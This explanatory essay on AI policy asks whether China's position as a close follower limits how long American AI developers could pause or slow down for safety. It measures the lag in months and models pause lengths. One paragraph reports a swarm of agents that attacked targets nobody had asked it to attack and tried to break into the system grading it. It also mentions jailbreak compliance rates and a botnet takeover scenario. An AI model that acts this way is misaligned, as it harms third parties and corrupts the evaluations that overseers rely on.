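# Do credible national AI followers reduce a leading developer's room to pause for safety?

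## What does a lead let a developer do, and why do people disagree about followers?

In late 2026, American developers have the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead to test its models and fix the problems it finds before anyone overtakes it. People who study AI risk disagree about how a capable rival in another country affects that option. Some think the rival leaves the leader less time for this work and makes the race more intense. Others think a leader with no close rival has too little reason to be careful, and that a rival able to threaten it, expose it or bargain with it gives it more reason.

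### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes compute, or computing power, which in practice means very large numbers of advanced chips. Research and serving customers also take compute. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend and checking whether it does.

A lead is the number of months a follower would need, at its current speed, to reach the leader's present capability. The leader can be a single company or the country that hosts the leading companies. The distinction matters because a country could be a year ahead of its rival while its own companies are weeks apart. A credible national follower is a state-backed or nationally based effort that could reach the leader's present level soon enough to affect the leader's decisions. In practice, the discussion is about China. According to *2028*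 (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build frontier AI.

Measuring a lead in months is convenient but can mislead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that much of the American lead could vanish overnight if China copied American models. China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lead in model capability also need not be a lead in anything else. As Bauschard observes in *The Race to What?* (2026), the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

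A pause is a complete stop in raising capability for a period. Pacing is raising capability below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. Racing is raising it as fast as possible. If a leader is eight months ahead of a follower that normally moves at the same speed, and the leader pauses, the follower catches up in eight months. If the leader instead slows to half speed, the follower catches up in sixteen. The leader's room to pause is the time before the follower catches up, whether the leader pauses or paces.

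Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and it comes in degrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a description of the range by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It runs from routine jobs that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter training data, to a model that builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human taking part or understanding the process. The further a leader moves along that range, the more capability it can gain in a month, and the more it gives up by pausing for that long.

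### Two arguments

The lead argument runs like this:

1. Safety work takes time, and a developer that is racing does not have enough of it.
2. A leader can give up time, up to the size of its lead, before anyone overtakes it.
3. The leader would use that time for safety work.
4. A closer follower leaves the leader less time to give up.

So a closer follower means less safety work on the most capable models.

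A lead gives a developer time to use before a follower catches up, and a smaller lead gives it less. This is close to arithmetic if the follower keeps going. How long safety work takes is also a factual question, though nobody has settled it. The claim that the leader would use the time for safety is about motives and is the easiest to doubt, since a company could just as well use the time to build products or get further ahead. The argument also depends on a second motive, because a follower that catches up ends the pause only if the leader minds losing its place.

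The counterweight argument is shorter:

1. A leader whom nobody can check may deploy its models recklessly.
2. A capable follower can impose costs on the leader, or can reveal the danger to everyone else.
3. The prospect of those costs, or of exposure, restrains the leader.

So a capable follower makes reckless deployment less likely.

Whether a follower can hurt or expose the leader is a question of fact, and the answer depends partly on the follower's capability. A weak rival may be unable to retaliate, and may not recognise a dangerous model when it sees one. The rest of the disagreement is again about motives, this time how reckless the leader would be if it were alone and how much it would fear being watched.

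The two lists don't contradict each other. The lead argument is about how much time a leader has, and the counterweight argument is about what the leader does with it. For example, suppose a leader is eighteen months ahead, faces no scrutiny, and spends a tenth of its lead on safety, or a little under two months. A follower then closes to six months behind, and the leader, now under scrutiny, spends half of its remaining lead on safety, or three months. The leader does more safety work even though its room to pause has fallen by two thirds.

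The result reverses if we assume the leader would have spent half its lead on safety anyway. The follower's arrival then cuts the safety work from nine months to three. The follower might also frighten the leader into cutting corners and spending a smaller share of its lead on safety, which would reduce the safety work further. Much of the disagreement about followers is therefore about how the leader would behave without them.

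### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early version of the lead argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a race dynamic arises when one project fears that another will overtake it. Even a project with no competitors could race if it did not know it was alone. Bostrom pointed to the Allied atomic bomb programme, which hurried to beat a German bomb that was not close to completion. While a project in such a race spends time on safety, another might win.

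Bostrom's 2017 paper "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" applied the idea to the publishing of research and code. Openness helps laggards keep up, which narrows the front-runner's lead and makes it harder for the front-runner to slow down or stop near the end, when it may most need to put safety measures in place. Bostrom also thought openness could make it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits of AI for itself, and he favoured letting outsiders supervise a project's goals and plans. This resembles the counterweight argument, except that his outsiders supervise the project rather than compete with it.

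### Anthropic's paper on 2028

By early 2025, Amodei was making the argument about countries. In an interview with ChinaTalk, an outlet that covers China and technology, he accepted the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself with regulation. He gave two reasons for staying in front. He did not trust authoritarian states to use powerful AI well, and he said there would be a "racing dynamic" without a lead.

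Anthropic developed this idea in a May 2026 paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has cut off China's backdoor access to American chips and to the outputs of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, that access continues and Chinese models trail by only a few months. If Chinese laboratories are close behind or level, Anthropic expects firms in both countries to feel more pressure to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments to be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. If the American lead is large, it expects talks with China about AI safety to go better, because the United States would have more influence.

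The argument about pressure is Bostrom's, applied to countries instead of projects. Anthropic presents it as a prediction about incentives and gives no example of a company that cut its testing because a Chinese model was close behind. The paper's figures are about the follower's own safety practices. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to worry about such a follower taking the lead, but they are not evidence about whether a close follower makes the leader careless.

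Anthropic says little about what the leader would do with its 12 to 24 months. It calls the lead "breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, but it does not propose that American companies slow down. In its favoured scenario, they keep releasing much stronger models while the gap grows, so nobody uses the lead to pause. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter piece on Anthropic's paper, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith and refusing to consider evidence against them. That seems a fair complaint about the paper's confidence, though not a refutation of the paper.

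### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two things had persuaded him. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

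Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination hard. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this, not that companies halt training.

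People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because developers would not have known how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time is now useful. He believes that even another year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

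That last claim is a judgement, and others who share his worries think the need is far greater. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, the lead would be too short even if every step of the lead argument is sound.

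*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if those projects escaped disaster, they could allow China to dominate democracies militarily. On this view, a larger lead leaves more room to slow down, so anything that extends the lead is a safety measure. Amodei accordingly asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

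Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, cites the Chinese technology observer Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that position may change once Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The ceiling also rests on the assumption that China would keep racing while America slowed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls that assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries.

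A single company also can't use a national lead on its own. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. If an American company paused for the full length of the US lead over China, an American competitor might pass it long before the pause ended. This is why Amodei's plan includes its middle step, and why Leicht and Singer warn that if a single major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before.

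People also disagree about Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public. He argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay happens to benefit Anthropic. There is some evidence the other way, including the access Anthropic has given to evaluators and some short voluntary delays. Another difficulty is that a developer must gain a lead before it can use it to slow down, and gaining it speeds up everyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, repeats the case for slowing down, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example from the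 front also draws others into the race to superintelligence.

### Who holds the counterweight view

Karpf also wants a check on the leader, but he wants the leader's own government to provide it, backed by fines. The counterweight argument relies on foreign rivals instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the bluntest version of it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that states would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of advanced AI and that the expectation of sabotage would deter the rival from trying.

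The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's preference for a closed group of states, argues that a catastrophic loss of control would harm countries outside the leading coalition as well as its members. A follower with no say in how the leader tests its models would still suffer if the tests missed something, so it has its own reason to want the leader to be careful. That reason alone doesn't give it the power to act, which its own AI capability is meant to provide.

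Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. He accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act before such an advantage became durable. If they believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. This challenges the idea that a leader with a large lead can safely slow down, since the follower could attack instead of trying to catch up. The threat of attack is also an uncomfortable restraint to rely on, because it could make one leader slow down and negotiate but make another hurry to finish or hide what it is doing.

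## How far behind are the national followers?

In 2026 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, and six months is a reasonable central estimate. A research group and two government testing centres reached similar figures using different tests. News reports often give the gap as a few percent, which sounds much smaller but can describe the same lag. No other country's developers are as close as China's on published scores.

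### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower. It treats scores within one point as equal.

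At the start of December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best American score had last been that low in mid-April, just before OpenAI released o3, which scored about 147, so China was between seven and eight months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

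Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to how far behind China is.

The newest estimate of the lag is six months. It is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October 2026 and which scored 162 on Epoch's index. The first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. The estimate comes from a comment by StanislavKrym on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), not from an Epoch publication, but it agrees well with the other estimates. Abu Baker had written that *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, wrongly expected China to be one to three months behind by now. StanislavKrym pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a lag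 of about six months in mid-2026, which shrank to two only after China stole an American model in the scenario.

These figures all measure past leads. If a Chinese model in October matches an American model from April, the American lead was six months in April. Nobody will know today's lead until a Chinese model matches today's best American one. It will be shorter than six months if Chinese developers speed up and longer if they slow down. A slowdown is quite possible, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

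The six-month gap is also the lead of the United States as a whole. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but that no model since then has stayed on top for much more than three months. Since 2023, every model to take first place has come from an American company.

### What government testers found

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrows its method from exam design. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then

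p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's ability scale, which gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an extra 400 points multiplies its odds of solving any given task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

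DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included private tests, so developers could not have trained on the questions. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

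CAISI's estimate seems better for those reasons. But CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the race, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests, so it helps that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested some of the same models. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks for the models to attack. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

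Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The table shows their results, including those from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), alongside results for other Chinese models.

| Chinese model | Release | Measured by | Ability | American model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
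| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Commenter using Epoch's index | Overall | GPT-5.5 Pro | About 6 months |

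The lag depends on the skill as well as the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is the clearest case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on 12. On these results, K3 looks close to the frontier.

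The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together. One test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on that test, against 76% for the leading American models. The institutes did not estimate how many months this gap represents.

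Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other things. But the test came after a large jump in American cyber ability in April 2026, and UK AISI had warned that its figure of four to seven months could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. A follower four months behind the leader's old level may need much longer to reach the new one.

### Why a gap of a few percent can be many months

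Bloomberg Intelligence reports the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it fell again, to about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

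We can't convert a percentage gap into months without knowing how fast the leader's score rises. Epoch AI calculated that the top score on its index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, or about 9% a year at a level of 150. At that level, a 6% gap would be 9 points, or nearly eight months of progress, and a 3% gap would be about four months. The rate has probably increased since. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models in early 2026 found an average gap of 8 points, or four months, which suggests a rise of about 2 points a month. Even at that rate, a 6% gap would be four or five months. Bloomberg Intelligence does not use Epoch's index, so this is an illustration, not a conversion of its figures.

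The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the 6% gap would shrink to less than 1%, but the time lag would stay the same.

Easy tests also shrink the measured gap. Suppose the leader's odds of solving any task are ten times the follower's. If the leader scores 75% on a hard test, the follower scores about 23%, a gap of 52 percentage points. If the leader scores 99.5% on an easy test, the follower scores about 95%, a gap of less than five points, even though the difference in ability is the same. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow this pattern. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average over mostly easy tests would make the two models look almost equal.

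Small differences in test procedure can change scores by as much as the whole reported gap. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that tells the model how to format its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

Different rankings give quite different percentages for the American lead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, a figure that Futurism links to scores from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15% earlier that year. The date also matters, because the gap will be small if measured just after a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

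Some experts estimate the lag in months without publishing a measurement. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress in April that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. The measurements are closer to Chan's estimate. Zhang's figure is shorter than every lag in the table and the shortest lag that Epoch recorded between 2023 and 2025.

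### What the months are worth

A six-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this improvement using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly software work. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

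If a follower moves along the same curve, a lag of L months divides its time horizon by 2^(L/3.6). Starting from 27 hours, that gives:

| Lag | Leader's horizon ÷ follower's | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

On these assumptions, a model six months behind succeeds half the time on tasks of about one working day, while the leader does so on tasks of more than three working days. This illustration assumes that progress was steady over the lag and that Chinese models have the same mix of strengths as American ones. The hacking results make the second assumption doubtful.

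UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, provides a partial check. The two best closed models UK AISI had tested completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one out of ten. This is consistent with a leader whose horizon is above 20 hours and a follower whose horizon is well below, but it is only one task, and nobody was defending the network.

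A lag of the same number of months now means a bigger gap in ability than it used to, because progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that this happened during 2024 on both METR's measure and its own index. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the leader's horizon would be only 1.8 times as long as that of a follower six months behind. China could therefore have stayed about six months behind throughout and still have fallen further behind in what its models can do.

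### Other countries

France has the strongest case after China for being a credible follower. Epoch gave Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, a score of 135. The best Chinese models at the time scored about 139. American models had passed 135 about eight months earlier, a lag that would be respectable even for a Chinese model. But Epoch's uncertainty range for the score is 125 to 136, and GPT-4 scored roughly 125 in March 2023. Because the score is so uncertain and is a year and a half old, it is weak evidence that Mistral could reach the American frontier of late 2026 soon enough to affect what American companies do.

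The score for the United Arab Emirates is older still. Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, scored about 102 in 2023. GPT-4 scored about 126 that year, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 117. A score from 2023 is weak evidence about Emirati models today, but it gives no reason to call the country a credible follower.

It is harder to say how far behind South Korea and India are, because Epoch's comparison covers only the gap between the United States and China, and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai don't estimate a lag for anyone else. Catching up may not be the right aim for such countries. Vishnoi, a commentator quoted by NDTV, argues that countries such as India should build their own computing capacity and ways of testing models instead of trying to copy frontier models. A country that took this advice might become better at checking other people's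 AI, but it would not be a follower in the sense used here.

Britain has no independent national effort at the level of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. Epoch lists the company's Gemini models as both American and British, and Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest scores in the world at the end of 2025.

That leaves China as the only country that clearly meets the definition of a credible national follower. Several Chinese developers are close to the frontier, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, so China's position does not depend on any one company.

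### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Companies finish and use models before they release them, and may never release some. If American companies typically hold a model for three months before release and Chinese companies hold one for a month, a measured lag of six months means a real lag of eight. If Chinese companies hold theirs for longer than American companies do, the real lag is shorter than six months. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well enough to correct for them. A secret state project could also be ahead of every public Chinese model and would not appear on any index.

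The gap between unreleased models matters most for a decision about pausing, because developers use their newest internal models to build the next ones. A government deciding whether to race has to guess the size of that gap from public scores, so an American company that holds back its best model makes its lead look smaller than it is, both to its own government and to China's.

Even a perfect measurement would describe the gap while both sides are moving at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important figure is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and part comes from American technology, including the outputs of American models. If American models improved more slowly, the part that depends on American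 technology might also grow more slowly.

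## How long a pause does a lead buy?

A developer with a six-month lead can pause for six months before a follower catches up, if the follower keeps its present speed. The pause can be longer if the follower has relied on the leader's models and slows down too, but must be shorter if the follower steals a model or speeds up as its own AI improves. The best argument that the United States has room to slow down is its advantage in compute, which is much larger than its lead in months. But making very capable AI safe may take many years, which is the best argument that the United States can't slow down for long enough.

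### The arithmetic

Let the follower's current speed be 1, so that it makes one month of progress each month. The leader is L months ahead and slows to a speed s, while the follower moves at a speed k. After t months the leader has made st months of progress and the follower has made kt, so the gap between them is

L − (k − s)t

The follower draws level when the gap reaches zero, which takes

T = L / (k − s)

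months. If s is as large as k or larger, the follower never draws level. For a lead of six months, the formula gives:

| Follower's speed (k) | Leader pauses (s = 0) | Leader at quarter speed (s = 0.25) | Leader at half speed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 10 months | 17 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 15 months | 40 months | Never draws level |

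The follower's speed might fall to 0.6 because it had relied on the leader's outputs for the other 40% of its progress. A full pause would then last ten months instead of six. The effect on pacing would be much bigger, because the leader's speed would be close to the follower's and the gap would close slowly.

Pacing lasts longer than a pause, but it doesn't always buy more delay. Suppose the leader's normal speed is also 1. Six months of pause and twelve months at half speed each put it six months behind its own schedule and use up its whole lead. If the follower slows to 0.6, using up the lead delays the leader by ten months if it pauses and by thirty if it runs at half speed.

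The leader can also choose when to use its lead. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for limits on research compute that change as models improve, rather than full pauses, which it says don't give people the most time at the capability levels that matter most. A leader that uses up its lead on a six-month pause today studies today's models and has no lead left when it builds more dangerous ones.

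Few leaders would want to pause until their lead was gone. A leader that insists on staying two months ahead can pause for only four months. It also has to guess L, and Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 range from four to 14 months.

### When AI speeds up the research

The formula assumes constant speeds, but recursive self-improvement breaks that assumption. A follower whose models help with its research gets faster as it catches up, so it closes the gap sooner than its current speed implies.

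For example, let the follower's speed grow exponentially at a rate g, starting from 1. Its progress after T months is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to L gives the length of a full pause:

T = ln(1 + gL) / g

If the follower's speed doubles every six months, g is about 0.116, and a six-month lead buys a pause of about 4.6 months.

The leader may benefit first, though. If AI doubles the leader's speed and leaves the follower's unchanged, the leader gains a month of lead for every month it works. It could stop work every other month and keep the same lead. But it now loses two months of progress, at its old speed, for each month it pauses. The follower may also get the same boost once it reaches the capability at which the leader sped up, and the lead could then shrink quickly.

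### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The hardest number to find is k. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the part of China's capability that comes from the United States includes smuggled chips, training environments that Chinese companies buy, espionage, and research help from American models. They pay most attention to distillation, because it may matter a lot and American companies could do something about it.

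Distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that it had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They can keep using those examples even if they lose access to American models.

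The largest counts come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American technology think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's total of at least 44.8 million exchanges that four Chinese companies had with Claude through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

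These counts are one company's allegations about its rivals, and they cover different periods. But if copying Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, we might expect the heaviest copiers to have the best models. Moonshot, which made the strongest Chinese model of October 2026, has less than an eighth of Alibaba's count, and DeepSeek's count is very small. Both could have copied other American models, or copied Claude more efficiently, so this is only weak evidence against copying having a large effect. SCSP itself accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

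People close to the subject disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that training on a stronger model's outputs gives a new model a good start at reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories wouldn't suffer massively without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would set them back temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data.

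Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers too, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. That would help weaker Chinese companies more than the strongest one, which needs a teacher better than itself.

If these writers are right, losing distillation alone would leave k closer to 1 than to 0.6. For k to fall to 0.6 and stay there, China would probably have to lose several kinds of American help at once. But nobody has measured this. *America First* suggests that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones without any treaty, but it calls this argument speculation and asks for a measure of how much each foreign release depends on American models.

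Even a follower that depends heavily on the leader wouldn't slow down on the first day of a pause, because it could still copy the leader's existing models. One way to enforce a pause, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave those models on sale. The follower would run out of things to copy only as it caught up.

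Suppose 0.6 of the follower's speed comes from its own work and 0.4 from copying, and the copied part shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. A six-month lead then allows a full pause of 15 × ln(1/0.6), or about 7.7 months, compared with six months if the follower doesn't slow down and ten if copying stops immediately. A leader moving at half speed would have about 24 months, compared with 12 and 60 in those two cases. To get closer to the larger figures, the leader would have to withhold its best models as well as slow down.

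Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also been building products on Chinese open models. If American companies cut themselves off from China completely, they could lose some speed too.

### Leaks, theft and chips

Research ideas are harder to contain than model outputs. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says companies learn by reading rivals' papers, talking to their models and hiring their researchers. It thinks these leaks keep the leading American and Chinese companies within about a year of each other. Stricter secrecy would lower k but also slow the leader. The group expects that researchers would quit if a government moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

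A follower that steals the weights of the leader's best model immediately matches the leader's capability, so L falls to zero and the formula gives a pause of zero months, however slow the follower's own research is. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because that would eliminate the lead just when the leader needed it for alignment work. In July 2026 Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas infers from this that a state's hackers could easily steal a laboratory's secrets. Taking over employee accounts isn't the same as copying a model's weights, but the break-in is some reason to doubt that the weights are safe.

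A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and build on it. Parrack adds that slowing down gives companies time to improve their security. That helps only if they use the time to do so, because a longer slowdown also gives thieves more time to try.

Chip controls affect how fast the follower advances. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper tests part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both.

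On that model, the controls reduce k for as long as they slow the growth of China's compute. By contrast, if China lost half its compute once and the remainder then grew at the old rate, China would fall behind by roughly the time its compute takes to double, and then continue at its old speed.

The newest American control applies to rented computing power. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

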